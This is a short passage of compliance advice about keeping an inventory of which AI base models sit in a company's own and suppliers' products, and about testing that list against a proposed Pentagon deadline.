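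The list should also include suppliers' products, with each supplier's written answer about the base model. Staff can test the list by picking a model and timing how long it takes to name every product that contains it. If this takes a week, the company would miss the Pentagon's proposed deadline and might be running a model it has promised a customer not to use.
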